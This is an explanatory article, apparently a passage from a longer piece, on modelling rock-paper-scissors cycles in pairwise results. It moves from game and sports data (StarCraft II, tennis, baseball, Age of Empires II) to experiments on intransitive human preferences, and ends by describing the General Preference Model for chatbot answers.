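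Colouring can therefore show that a plane is related to an attribute, but not that the attribute is the right name for it. The Pokémon file lists two types, six combat statistics and a generation for each creature, so four planes allow 36 possible matches, and some may look convincing by chance. Attributes can also be correlated. In Vertica's data, differences in speed and special attack have a correlation of 0.46, so a plane that follows one will partly follow the other. Colouring also can't reveal an attribute that matters but is missing from the file.

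In an example from Lechon-Alonso and colleagues, the names sound more like human values. They generated 800 random strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate with or exploit each other. One plane accounted for 90% of the variation in performance. The researchers coloured it by two settings of the strategies: how inclined each was to cooperate, and whether it copied its opponent's moves or did the opposite. They called strategies inclined to cooperate "trusting", those that copied "law-enforcing" and those that did the opposite "deceptive".

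The strategies form two fan-shaped groups in the plane, so two equally trusting strategies can be far apart if one copies its opponent and the other doesn't. The plane therefore doesn't measure how trusting a strategy is. Seven of the labelled strategies form a cycle, so no position in the plane is best. Similarly, the Pokémon plane separates water, fire and grass without ranking creatures by any quality. The word "deceptive" is also too strong for the setting it describes, which only makes a strategy do the opposite of its opponent's last move.

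## StarCraft II, tennis and baseball: do professional results need extra dimensions?

In Pokémon, an analyst can check a model's planes against the rules, but professional sport has no designer's table of who should beat whom. Analysts instead usually test how well a model predicts matches it wasn't fitted to. In such tests, extra dimensions improved predictions for StarCraft II but not for tennis. In baseball, a model that groups pairs of teams did better than one with planes. But because players improve and decline, results pooled over several years can look like a cycle even if there was a clear ranking every year.

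### Limiting the matrix instead of choosing vectors

Lee and Chen don't give players vectors at all. They estimate the log-odds matrix directly, looking for the skew-symmetric matrix that makes the observed results most probable, subject to the limit

2 × (λ1 + λ2 + …) ≤ C × n

The λs are the weights of the matrix's planes, n is the number of players and C is a number the analyst chooses. The left-hand side is the matrix's nuclear norm. The limit applies to the planes' total weight, not their number, so the matrix can combine a few planes that have large weights with many that have small ones.

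The fitting program repeatedly adjusts the matrix to make the results more probable. If an adjustment breaks the limit, the program subtracts the same amount from every plane's weight and drops any plane whose weight would fall below zero. In the card game with ten players, the weights were 6.31, 1.96, 1.00, 0.51 and 0.16. Subtracting 1 from each would leave two planes, with weights of 5.31 and 0.96.

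This makes the problem convex, so a program can't get stuck at a solution that is better than those near it but not the best overall. The blade-chest model isn't convex. Reversing the sign of every blade and chest leaves its predictions unchanged, because each product contains two reversed numbers. But halfway between these two equally good fits, every blade and chest is zero, so the model predicts that every match is even. The fit is worse there than on either side, and a program fitting a model like this can get stuck at an inferior solution.

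With log-odds, the two fits are the same matrix, so there is no valley. The average of any two matrices within the limit is also within it, and fits the results at least as well as the worse of the two. A limit on the number of planes would not have this property, because the average of two one-plane matrices can have two planes.

### What the error bound guarantees

Lee and Chen proved that, with high probability,

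average squared error in the win probabilities ≤ constant × C × √(1/(p × n))

where p is the share of possible matches that take place. If each player plays four times as many matches, the bound halves. They also proved that no method can improve on this rate in general. The constant is unspecified, so the bound describes how fast the error shrinks but doesn't give its size for a particular dataset.

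The theorem assumes that the true matrix is within the limit and that all pairs are roughly equally likely to meet, but professional players often meet opponents of similar strength. Tang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between opponents' ratings in StarCraft and 0.19 in tennis. Lee and Chen note that a version of the theorem holds without equal meeting rates, but the error may shrink at a different rate.

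The bound covers the average over all pairs, so the estimate for a particular pair can still be far off. If the data is much denser and the number of planes is fixed, another theorem bounds the largest error for any pair and the error in players' coordinates in a standard form. But even exact coordinates wouldn't show what a plane reflects, such as aggression or patience.

### StarCraft II and tennis

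The StarCraft II data cover professional matches from 2010 to 2016, played with one version of the game. The tennis data cover men's professional matches from 2000 to 2018. Lee and Chen trained their model on half of the matches, used 20% to choose C, then refitted it on both parts and predicted the results of the remaining 30%.

| | StarCraft II | Tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 1,958 | 723 |
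| Pairs that met at least once | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| Chosen value of C | 2.98 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy, Lee and Chen's model | 0.766 | 0.652 |
| Accuracy, Bradley-Terry | 0.713 | 0.658 |

The StarCraft II gain is about 53 more correct predictions per thousand matches, much larger than the earlier blade-chest gains on sushi, jokes and Street Fighter. In tennis, the model does slightly worse than Bradley-Terry. Lee and Chen suggest that StarCraft players can choose among many combat units and strategies, while professional tennis players have to be well-rounded because opponents quickly exploit weaknesses.

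However, the tennis result doesn't show that adding planes to a ranking is useless, because the limit also restricts the ranking. For a pure ranking, the smallest possible C is twice the standard deviation of the players' scores. The value chosen for tennis therefore allows a standard deviation of at most 0.215, so a player one standard deviation above average can beat an average player at most 55% of the time. The value chosen for StarCraft allows a standard deviation of up to 1.49, which raises that maximum to 82%. A fairer test for tennis would leave the ranking unrestricted and limit only the cyclic part.

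Lee and Chen also tested the method on simulated games with 500 to 2,000 players, where it always outperformed Bradley-Terry. These games favoured the method because their planes came from random numbers scattered around the origin and contained hardly any ranking for Bradley-Terry to capture.

### Where the 70% comes from

Lee and Chen report that 70% of triples of StarCraft players violate stochastic transitivity. A triple can violate this strict condition even if it has a clear ranking, so fewer than 70% may be cycles.

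A violation rate of 70% is not in itself a sign of rock-paper-scissors, because random numbers would produce a rate of 75%. If the three log-odds in each triple were independent and equally likely to favour either player, a quarter of triples would be cycles. The rest would have a ranking, but only a third of those would have their largest margin between the best and worst players, as the condition requires. The StarCraft estimates can't be pure noise, though, since they predict hidden matches well.

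The percentage also comes almost entirely from pairs that never met. It covers all 1,249,168,756 possible triples of the 1,958 players. If the observed pairs were spread at random, only about 8,600 of these triples would have results for all three pairs. The real number is probably higher, because players who enter the same tournaments tend to share opponents, but it must still be a tiny fraction of the total.

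For the other triples, the limit on the matrix can itself create violations. Suppose there are only three players, A beats B and B beats C, each with log-odds of 1, and A has never played C. Bradley-Terry predicts log-odds of 2 for A against C. With three players, Lee and Chen's limit caps the sum of the squared log-odds. Any value other than 0 for A against C would add to that sum without helping to fit any result, so the best fit makes them even. The model then predicts that A does better against B than against the weaker C, which counts as a violation although nobody has observed one. In larger datasets, results against shared opponents can move the estimate away from 0, but the limit still pulls it towards 0.

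A more informative count would include only triples in which every pair had met many times. It would separate cycles from other violations and give a margin of error for each.

### Changes in form

Lee and Chen acknowledge that their model ignores when matches took place. In the following example, each season's results fit a Bradley-Terry ranking exactly, but the pooled results form a cycle.

| Season | A's score | B's score | C's score | Pair that meets | Log-odds for the favourite |
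|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2 | 1 | 0 | A and B | A by 1 |
| 2014 | 0 | 2 | 1 | B and C | B by 1 |
| 2015 | 1 | 0 | 2 | C and A | C by 1 |

Without dates, this looks like a rock-paper-scissors cycle. Testing the model on randomly chosen hidden matches wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they would come from the same seasons as the training matches. A model that allows the cycle would predict them better than fixed scores would, even though no cycle existed at any time. The StarCraft II result has this weakness because the split between training and test matches ignored dates, which lets later matches help predict earlier ones.

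Tang and colleagues avoided the problem by predicting each game before its result was known. Their StarCraft data come from the same website as Lee and Chen's but include 22,056 players and 427,042 games. Their tennis data include 7,245 players and 190,230 matches. In the table below, lower losses are better, and always predicting a 50% chance gives a loss of 0.693.

| Method | StarCraft | Tennis |
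|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.571 | 0.624 |
| Glicko | 0.569 | 0.623 |
| TrueSkill | 0.583 | 0.621 |
| Vector model with four planes | 0.583 | 0.637 |
| Separate win rate for each pair | 0.675 | 0.682 |

Glicko, like TrueSkill, gives each player one rating and a measure of its uncertainty. All these ratings change after each game, so they can partly follow a player's form. Elo beats the vector model in both sports, and a separate win rate for each pair is hardly better than a coin toss. With only about 39 games per StarCraft player and 53 per tennis player, most pairs have rarely or never played each other.

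These figures show that the advantage of extra dimensions can disappear when models are tested on matches played after the ones they were trained on. They don't directly contradict Lee and Chen's figures, because the players are different and the vector model has the disadvantages mentioned earlier: it has to learn the ranking through its planes, and its fitting problem isn't convex.

Tang and colleagues also found evidence that form matters. They tested whether players' current Elo ratings add information beyond scores fixed for the whole period. Ratings that change quickly clearly did in both sports. In StarCraft, the information added by ratings that change slowly was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

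A test on StarCraft matches played after the training period would help to separate cycles from changes in players' form. It would compare Lee and Chen's model with a single-score model whose scores change over time.

### Cycles in tennis forecasts

Clegg and Cartlidge (2025) used such a test by date for tennis in *Capturing Intransitive Dominance in Tennis Forecasting*. Their example of a cycle is Rafael Nadal, Roger Federer and Nikolay Davydenko. Nadal won 24 of his 40 matches against Federer, Federer won 19 of 21 against Davydenko, and Davydenko won 6 of 11 against Nadal.

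The first two records give odds of 1.5 to 1 and 9.5 to 1. If single scores fitted both exactly, Nadal would have a 93% chance of beating Davydenko in each match, so his 6 losses in 11 matches are strong evidence against those scores. They are much weaker evidence that Davydenko was the favourite, because a player with a 40% chance in each match would still win at least 6 of 11 about a quarter of the time. Career totals also combine matches from different years and surfaces, and anyone searching thousands of triples will find some striking ones by chance.

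Clegg and Cartlidge represent past tennis results as a network of arrows between players. The arrows depend on the share of games each player won, with more weight given to matches that were recent, on a similar surface or in an important tournament. A neural network designed to detect cycles then predicts new matches. The data cover about 40,000 men's and women's matches from 2012 to 2025, and Clegg and Cartlidge reserve the latest 12,052 for testing.

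The model picked the winner in 65.7% of test matches, but it didn't improve on Weighted Elo, a version of Elo that accounts for the share of games won. Combining the two forecasts significantly improved on Weighted Elo alone. Clegg and Cartlidge found some indication that the gain was larger in cyclic matchups. But the network also contains information about surfaces and tournaments, so the improvement may not come from cycles.

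### Groups of pairs in baseball

Baseball teams meet more often than most tennis players do. In the American League, pairs in the same division play about 20 times a season, and other pairs about five to seven times. Spearing, Tawn and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data*, analysed each season from 2010 to 2018 separately. Their model is

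log-odds that A beats B = r(A) − r(B) + d(A, B)

where d is the pair's deviation from what the scores predict. The model sorts the pairs into groups, and all pairs in a group share one deviation. With one level of deviation, for example 0.5, there are three groups, with deviations of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. It also allows several teams to share the same score.

The Bayesian analysis starts with probabilities for the number of levels and revises them using the results. The program repeatedly moves pairs between groups, splits or merges groups, and adds or removes empty ones. This produces many possible groupings, so the final estimates reflect uncertainty about which is right.

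Scores and deviations can partly replace each other, so Spearing and colleagues fix all deviations for one team at zero. This determines the remaining numbers, but their values depend on which team is chosen. In rock-paper-scissors with log-odds of 1, fixing rock's deviations gives scores of 0 for rock, −1 for scissors and 1 for paper. The whole cycle then appears in the deviation between scissors and paper, which is 3. If we fix paper's deviations instead, the 3 appears between rock and scissors. To avoid this dependence, the researchers interpret the difference between their model's log-odds and those of a fitted Bradley-Terry model, which is 1 for each matchup in this example.

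For 2018, the results favoured one level of deviation. The probability of no deviations, which would be the Bradley-Terry model, fell from an initial 14% to almost zero. The model ranked Baltimore last of the 15 teams and Tampa Bay fifth, yet Baltimore won 11 of their 19 games. Baltimore's estimated log-odds of beating Tampa Bay were 0.78 higher than the Bradley-Terry prediction, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 1.22, so its odds were about twice what the ranking suggested. However, this pair was chosen from 105 after the season, and a team with a 30% chance in each game would win at least 11 of 19 about once in a hundred times.

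Spearing and colleagues also hid a random 30% of each season's games, repeating this 100 times. The table shows how much lower each model's average logistic loss was than that of a coin toss, in thousandths, with 95% intervals in brackets. Larger numbers are better.

| | Grouped pairs | Bradley-Terry | Blade-chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 64 (36 to 69) | 23 (21 to 25) | 33 (13 to 42) |
| 2017 | 36 (10 to 50) | 13 (11 to 15) | 13 (−4 to 22) |
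| 2018 | 73 (65 to 79) | 46 (44 to 47) | 48 (19 to 56) |
| Average, 2010–2018 | 47 | 17 | 21 |

The grouped model did best in all nine seasons, and its interval overlaps with Bradley-Terry's only in 2017. In 2018, its loss was about 0.620, compared with 0.647 for Bradley-Terry. A forecaster who knew the true odds would have the same losses if every favourite had a 69% or 65% chance of winning, respectively.

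The small gain from blade-chest suggests that many deviations don't fit a plane, where a team's position affects its results against everyone. The grouped model can give Baltimore an advantage over Tampa Bay without changing Baltimore's odds against any other team. But it can't predict a deviation for two teams that have never met, so it would be little use for StarCraft II, where 98% of pairs have no results.

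The random division may again have made the test too easy. Baseball teams usually play each other several times over consecutive days, so games from the same series could end up in both the training and test data. If Tampa Bay had injured players during one series against Baltimore, the model could learn the effect from some of those games and use it to predict the others. A lasting difference in style, by contrast, should also affect games between the same teams later in the season.

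Spearing and colleagues ignored home advantage to compare their model fairly with earlier ones. The omission probably didn't matter much, since after 2011 no team hosted more than 57% of the games in any pairing. They did not name the groups, but they expect that experts might recognise styles of play in some of them.

### Counter categories

Lin, Shih and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Clustering Counter Relationships of Team Compositions in PvP Games*, group the competitors instead of the pairs. They studied choices that players make before a match, such as a civilization in Age of Empires II, a deck of cards in Hearthstone or a team of heroes in League of Legends. Their method first gives each choice a Bradley-Terry score. It then sorts the choices into counter categories and estimates how much each category over- or underperforms against each of the others:

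win probability = Bradley-Terry probability + correction for the two categories

With nine categories, a designer can read the corrections in a nine-by-nine table instead of comparing hundreds of pairs. But the corrections are added to a probability rather than to log-odds, so the formula doesn't keep the total between 0 and 1.

The analyst chooses the maximum number of categories. The table shows the percentage of matchups in hidden data for which the method correctly identified which side was stronger or whether the sides were equal.

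| Game | Scores only | 3 categories | 9 categories | 27 categories | 81 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial game with three types | 56.5 | 56.5 | 79.7 | 80.1 | 79.7 |
| Age of Empires II | 64.5 | 64.5 | 67.7 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| Hearthstone | 81.2 | 81.3 | 85.2 | 91.3 | 94.8 |
| League of Legends | 51.1 | 51.1 | 50.9 | 51.0 | 51.0 |

The model overfit the League of Legends data, meaning it learned details of the training data that don't carry over to new matches. With 81 categories, its accuracy was 90.9% on the training data but only 51.0% on hidden data. The 182,527 games contain 348,498 different teams, so nearly every team appears only once. The model therefore had almost no repeated results from which to learn which teams counter which.

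Age of Empires II and Hearthstone have far fewer choices and over a million matches each, so the corrections improve predictions of hidden results. But these corrections are averages over many players and don't show that individual players have stable styles that form cycles.

In *Online Learning of Counter Categories and Ratings in PvP Games*, Lin and Wu (2025) developed a version that updates scores and categories after every match. With up to 81 categories, it correctly predicted 75.0 ± 1.2% of hidden matchups in Age of Empires II and 94.4 ± 0.8% in Hearthstone, close to the original method's accuracy. Multidimensional Elo's accuracy was only 51.0 ± 3.1% and 61.1 ± 5.8%, but those two figures come from Lin and colleagues, who used a step size of 16. Ordinary Elo with the same step size scored 52.4% in Age of Empires II, and Lin and Wu raised that to 64.7% by reducing the step size to 0.1.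 Multidimensional Elo might have improved in the same way, so its low scores are weak evidence against planes.

### The number and borders of groups

Group labels avoid the problem of rotation, which is that an analyst can turn a plane by any angle without changing its predictions. An analyst can renumber the groups, but this doesn't change which civilizations belong together.

The borders between groups can still be arbitrary. Suppose 12 civilizations are evenly spaced around a circle, like the hours on a clock. There are four ways to divide them into three groups of four neighbours. One puts 12, 1, 2 and 3 together, while another puts 1, 2, 3 and 4 together. By symmetry all four fit equally well, so choosing one is as arbitrary as choosing a rotation.

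The number of categories is no easier to interpret. The artificial game in the table has three types of team, which beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors, but the method did no better with three categories than with scores alone, and it needed nine to predict well. With 3, 9 or 27 categories, Lin and Wu's version did no better than scores alone, and with 81 it reached only 65.3%. The number of categories that gives good predictions therefore depends on the fitting method as well as on the game.

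In Age of Empires II, accuracy kept rising up to 81 categories, although the game has only 45 civilizations. In the fit that Lin and colleagues examined most closely, every civilization then had its own category, so there were no groups to interpret. The number of categories in use also depended heavily on a training penalty. With a maximum of 27 categories, one value of the penalty led to 26 in use on average, and another to only one.

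Lin and colleagues inspected the members of the nine categories they found for Age of Empires II, then named each category. The names include "Heavy Cavalry Group", "Archery Group" and "Economic Powerhouses", and many of them fit what players know about the game. But the category named for cavalry and horse archers includes the Mayans, who have no cavalry in the game. Civilizations can share a pattern of results for different reasons, so a name based on most members may be wrong for the others.

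Lin and colleagues warn that retraining may give different results and recommend training several models for important decisions. They trained five models for their accuracy tests but took the named categories from the first. Counting how often each pair of civilizations shares a category across all five would show which groupings are stable.

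## Cycles produced by named criteria

Researchers who study games usually start from results and then try to name the dimensions. Psychologists and economists have also started from named criteria, using a few to describe options and recording what people choose. In these experiments, some people's choices form cycles, which simple rules for combining criteria can explain. But the same cycle can come from other criteria, from a single criterion, or from a group of people who each have a consistent ranking.

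### Three qualities in a spouse

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) argued that utility theory, which gives each option one value per person, fails to describe people's preferences in many economic situations. *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, by Bar-Hillel and Margalit, describes an informal experiment that was part of his evidence. May asked 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

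| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent | Plain | Well off |
| B | Intelligent | Very good-looking | Poor |
| C | Fairly intelligent | Good-looking | Rich |

Seventeen of the 62 students had cyclic preferences, and all 17 preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. A student who picks whichever partner is better on most qualities would have these preferences. A beats B on intelligence and wealth, B beats C on intelligence and looks, and C beats A on looks and wealth. The other 45 students ranked the partners consistently, 21 of them by intelligence.

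The direction of the cycles is better evidence than their number. If all 62 students had tossed coins, about 15 or 16 would have produced a cycle, but only half of those cycles would have gone in May's direction. Careless answers can also produce cycles mostly in one direction if they lean towards the popular choice in each pair. If each choice independently had a two-thirds chance of following May's cycle, about 18 students would produce that cycle and only two the reverse. This explanation doesn't fit all the results, since only about nine students would then have ranked the options by intelligence. But each student judged each pair only once, so the experiment can't show whether the 17 students with cycles would have repeated their choices.

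### One person or three people

Replacing the descriptions with ranks gives a table that can also describe three people, here called Ann, Ben and Cara.

| | Intelligence, or Ann | Looks, or Ben | Wealth, or Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Ann ranks three options A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cara ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox, known since the 18th century. If a researcher asks one of the three at random for each comparison, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3.

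*A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (1953) proved that larger groups can produce any pattern of majority favourites between pairs of options. One method uses two people for each pair. To make A the favourite over B, one person ranks A first, B second and the rest in some order. The other ranks the rest first, in the reverse order, followed by A and then B. Both prefer A to B, but they disagree about every other pair, so their votes there cancel out. The majority shrinks as a share of the votes when options are added. With three options, the favourite in each pair gets 4 votes out of 6, and with ten it gets 46 out of 90.

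The strength of such a cycle is also limited. A consistent person can agree with at most two of the statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A". So if the same mix of people judges every pair, the probabilities of agreement with the three statements can't sum to more than 2. In the softened rock-paper-scissors game, each winning move has a probability of 0.7. These probabilities sum to 2.1, so no group of people with consistent rankings could produce them.

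The limit disappears if different people judge different pairs. If only Ann compares A with B, only Ben compares B with C and only Cara compares C with A, the result is a perfect cycle. Something similar can happen when a chatbot dataset pools answers from many people.

### When differences don't count in proportion

Counting criteria ignores how much better one option is than another. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, described a broader model that includes both weighted totals and, as an extreme case, counting. In his additive difference model, a person compares two options on one criterion at a time, turns each difference into an advantage or a disadvantage, and adds these up. With log-odds, the model is

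log-odds that A beats B = φ1(u1(A) − u1(B)) + φ2(u2(A) − u2(B)) + …

Here u1(A) is how good the person thinks A is on the first criterion, and φ1 is an increasing function that determines how much a difference on that criterion matters. Reversing the sign of a difference reverses the sign of its effect without changing the effect's size.

If each function multiplies the difference by a fixed weight, the criteria combine into one score, as in the earlier examples. Other functions can produce cycles. Suppose a partner gets 3 points for ranking first on a quality, 2 for second and 1 for third. A is then 1 point ahead of B on two qualities and 2 points behind on the third. The same is true of B against C and C against A.

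| How differences count | Log-odds in each matchup |
|---|---|
| In proportion to their size | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 |
| By their square roots | 1 + 1 − 1.41 = 0.59 |
| Equally, whatever their size | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 |
| By their squares | 1 + 1 − 4 = −2 |

In the last row the cycle is reversed, with B beating A, C beating B and A beating C. The criteria and the points are the same in every row, so the direction of a cycle doesn't show which option is better on most criteria.

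Tversky proved exactly when the model is sure to be transitive:

- With one criterion, it always is.
- With two criteria, the functions must be the same apart from a change of units, so that φ1(d) = φ2(t × d) for some fixed positive t.
- With three or more criteria, every function must multiply differences by a fixed weight.

The condition for transitivity is less strict with two criteria, because a lead on one is weighed against a single deficit on the other. If the functions match, the larger difference, measured in common units, decides the favourite. A weighted total therefore predicts every favourite, although it may not give the exact odds. With three criteria, two small leads can combine against one large deficit, and any curve in the functions changes the balance. If even one function is curved, some possible set of options would break transitivity, though an experiment may not include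 such a set.

People who ignore small differences are using a very uneven function. Tversky's example is an employer who cares most about intelligence but doesn't fully trust the test. If two applicants' scores are more than three points apart, the employer picks the higher scorer, and otherwise the more experienced one. Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. Suppose one applicant scored 115 and has seven years of experience, another scored 117 and has three years, and a third scored 120 and has none. The employer prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, but the third to the first.

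### Tversky's gambles

To see whether anyone chooses this way, Tversky offered students pairs of gambles in which they could win a prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring chances were hard to tell apart. Tversky expected some students to pick the larger prize when two gambles had neighbouring chances, and the better chance when the chances were far apart.

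Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed this tendency. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight chose between every pair 20 times. Six students' majority choices contained cycles, all in the expected direction. One student chose a over c 14 times, c over e 12 times and e over a 17 times. The violations were significant for five students in his statistical test.

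Afterwards, one student said he picked the higher prize when the gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart, which matched his choices. He didn't think this would lead to cycles. The students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

Tversky also gave 36 other students the original gambles and two altered sets. Thirteen students met the screening criterion with the original set, six when he doubled the gaps between the chances, and eight when he narrowed the gaps between the prizes. This is good evidence that the cycles depended on the chances and prizes, because changing the gaps changed how many people showed the pattern. Researchers can't run this kind of test on results from StarCraft II or tennis, because they can't adjust a player's suspected style and replay the matches.

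### Consistent people who change their minds

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), objected that one person's majority choices can form a cycle even if the person never had cyclic preferences. In their example, a professor teaches in a different building on each of three days and always meets her student at whichever of two places is closer to where she has just taught. Over many meetings, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. She has a consistent ranking every day, and her only criterion is distance. Her three days correspond to Ann, Ben and Cara.

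Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested whether a person's choice shares around a cycle of three options summed to more than 2, the limit for any mix of consistent rankings. With five or fewer options, if no triple exceeds this limit in either direction, some mix of rankings can reproduce all the choice probabilities exactly. The student who chose a over c, c over e and e over a had shares of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.85, which sum to 2.15. That is 43 of 60 choices, only three more than the limit allows. This student exceeded the limit on six triples, but a test of all of them together gave p = 0.34, so chance could easily explain the excess.

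By this test, only one of Tversky's eight students clearly exceeded the limits. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 sets of group data from other studies, including May's. Twelve were outside the limits, four of them significantly, which is about what chance would produce. They then ran their own experiment with 18 unscreened students, who chose between gambles in three sets: updated versions of Tversky's gambles, gambles with equal average winnings, and gambles for prizes such as film rentals. One student significantly exceeded the limits, on two of the sets.

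These results show that a mix of consistent rankings can explain most of the data, but not that it is the right explanation. Suppose someone always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but picks the less preferred option a third of the time. The probability of choosing the preferred option is then 2/3 for each pair, exactly at the limit, so this person would pass the test despite having cyclic preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mix of intransitive preferences might explain the same choices, but argue that their model is simpler.

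Later analyses found more evidence of real cycles. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies that compared a mix of consistent rankings with a model that allows any probabilities. The studies found strong evidence against the mix for three of Tversky's eight students and for about a quarter of the participants in four replications. Ranyard and colleagues then fitted two models in which people compare gambles one criterion at a time. One is a simple additive difference model, and in the other people ignore small differences. A version that predicts cyclic majorities fitted best for two thirds of the participants for whom the models made predictions.

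So a minority of people probably do have cyclic preferences in this task, which Tversky designed to produce them, but the results often leave it unclear how people combine the criteria. The additive difference model clearly beat the threshold model for only about a fifth of all participants, even though everyone knew that the criteria were the chance of winning and the prize. Many participants with consistent choices may have used only one criterion, as *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2020) found in an earlier analysis. If so, those participants' rankings would reveal nothing about how they trade one criterion against the other.

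### A majority vote among latent dimensions

In May's experiment, the researcher chose the criteria. Rahul Makhijani and Johan Ugander turned the same counting rule into a model that infers its dimensions from results, in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*. Each item has three numbers, and each match consists of three separate contests, one per dimension. A higher number makes an item more likely to win that contest, but random noise can reverse the result. Whichever item wins at least two contests wins the match. If A's chances in the three contests are p1, p2 and p3, then

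probability that A beats B = p1·p2 + p1·p3 + p2·p3 − 2·p1·p2·p3

Suppose being better on one of May's qualities wins that contest 90% of the time. A's chances against B on the three qualities are then 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, so A wins at least two of the three contests 83% of the time. The same is true of B against C and C against A. These three 83% probabilities sum to 2.48, which is above the limit for a mix of consistent rankings. Makhijani and Ugander proved that three dimensions can produce cycles of any length in which every favourite is almost certain to win. Three dimensions can also match any win probabilities among three items as closely as desired, but not every set of win probabilities among five or more.

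They also proved that any model that represents items with numbers and can produce a cycle has the same fitting problem as blade-chest, because its likelihood isn't concave. In a cycle, A is likely to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A. Averaging these three matchups gives a matchup between two copies of the average item, so each copy must have a 50% chance of winning. But if the logarithm of the win probability were concave, the first copy would have more than a 50% chance, because the first item does in all three original matchups.

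Makhijani and Ugander compared their model with blade-chest, giving each model three numbers per item. The table shows the typical difference between predicted and actual win rates in held-out data.

| Data | Cyclic triples | Blade-chest | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke ratings | 90 of 161,700 | 0.031 ± 0.002 | 0.021 ± 0.001 |
| Street Fighter IV | 476 of 6,545 | 0.060 ± 0.002 | 0.060 ± 0.003 |
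| Seven elections | 0 to 18 per election | 0.014 to 0.032 | 0.015 to 0.032 |

The majority-vote model had a third less error on jokes, but this probably has little to do with cycles. Only about one triple in 1,800 was cyclic, and the majority-vote model predicted fewer cycles than blade-chest (49 versus 142). That model may have been better at turning differences in popularity into odds. The two models tied on Street Fighter, and blade-chest did slightly better in four of the seven elections. The comparison doesn't include the errors of a single-score model, so it doesn't show that any of these datasets needed extra dimensions.

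The axes of the majority-vote model mean more than the axes of a plane, because mixing two of the model's dimensions generally changes its predictions, whereas rotating a plane doesn't. The model's axes still may not be unique, especially when there are few items. With n items, the model has 3n − 3 free numbers after we fix the zero point of each dimension, and there are n(n − 1)/2 win probabilities to fit. With fewer than six items, there are more free numbers than probabilities, so different sets of numbers can fit equally well. With six or more, the fit could be unique, but counting doesn't prove that it is.

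Makhijani and Ugander fitted each model five times and found different solutions that fitted almost equally well. They don't report whether the dimensions matched between runs, and they didn't compare the dimensions with any measured quality of the jokes, candidates or fighters. They calculated how much of the variation in the items' three numbers lay along one combined direction, which was 72% for jokes and 53% for Street Fighter. It was also 51% for simulated items with three unrelated dimensions, where about a third would be expected, so the method can make dimensions look more closely related than they are.

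### What a cycle reveals about criteria

Suppose a researcher knows only that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. Any of the following could have produced these results:

| Source of the choices | Criteria | Are anyone's preferences cyclic? |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben and Cara take turns choosing | Unknown | No |
| One person judges by intelligence, looks or wealth, at random | Three | No |
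| The professor picks the nearest meeting place | One | No |
| One person counts qualities but errs a third of the time | Three | Yes |

Even someone who cares only about money can have good reason to choose in a cycle. In an example from Bar-Hillel and Margalit, three lotteries pay different amounts depending on which of three equally likely events happens. A pays $100, $200 or $300, B pays $300, $100 or $200, and C pays $200, $300 or $100. All three have the same prizes, so they have the same average payout. But A pays more than B in two of the three events, B pays more than C in two, and C pays more than A in two. If two people each hold one lottery and the larger payout wins a bet, it makes sense to choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

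A model fitted to any of these tables would have the same plane, with three points 120° apart. Searching that plane would not identify the criteria, because with only three items, any list of scores that averages zero exactly matches some direction in it. Intelligence, looks and wealth would each match a direction, but so would height or alphabetical order. More items make a chance match less likely, but the number of planes still doesn't give the number of criteria, since the card game needed many planes for a single skill.

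A well-established cycle rules out one fixed score per option. The cycle also rules out any fixed mix of consistent rankings if the same people judged every pair and the three probabilities clearly sum to more than 2. But identifying the criteria takes other evidence, such as repeated choices by the same person after a researcher changes one quality. If partner B became richer than A, a student who counts qualities should switch from A to B, while a student who ranks by intelligence should still choose A.

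## The General Preference Model of chatbot answers

The General Preference Model, or GPM, applies the mathematics of planes to chatbot answers. Zhang and colleagues built it from a language model that reads a question with one answer and returns a vector instead of a single score. It did better than a Bradley-Terry reward model on a standard benchmark and fitted artificial cycles perfectly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its planes can capture aspects of preference such as helpfulness, correctness and style, even though the training data doesn't label them. Their experiments don't test this, and if such qualities simply add together, no amount of preference data can assign them to separate planes.

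### From an answer to a vector

The language model first turns the question and answer into a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. A small added layer converts the hidden state into two, four, six or eight coordinates, and the program divides them by a common factor so that their squares add up to 1. Each answer therefore has a vector of length 1. Pairs of coordinates form planes, and another small layer, which uses only the question, gives each plane a weight λ. If A has coordinates x1, x2, x3, … and B has coordinates y1, y2, y3, …, then

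log-odds that A beats B = 10 × [λ1 × (x1·y2 − x2·y1) + λ2 × (x3·y4 − x4·y3) + …]

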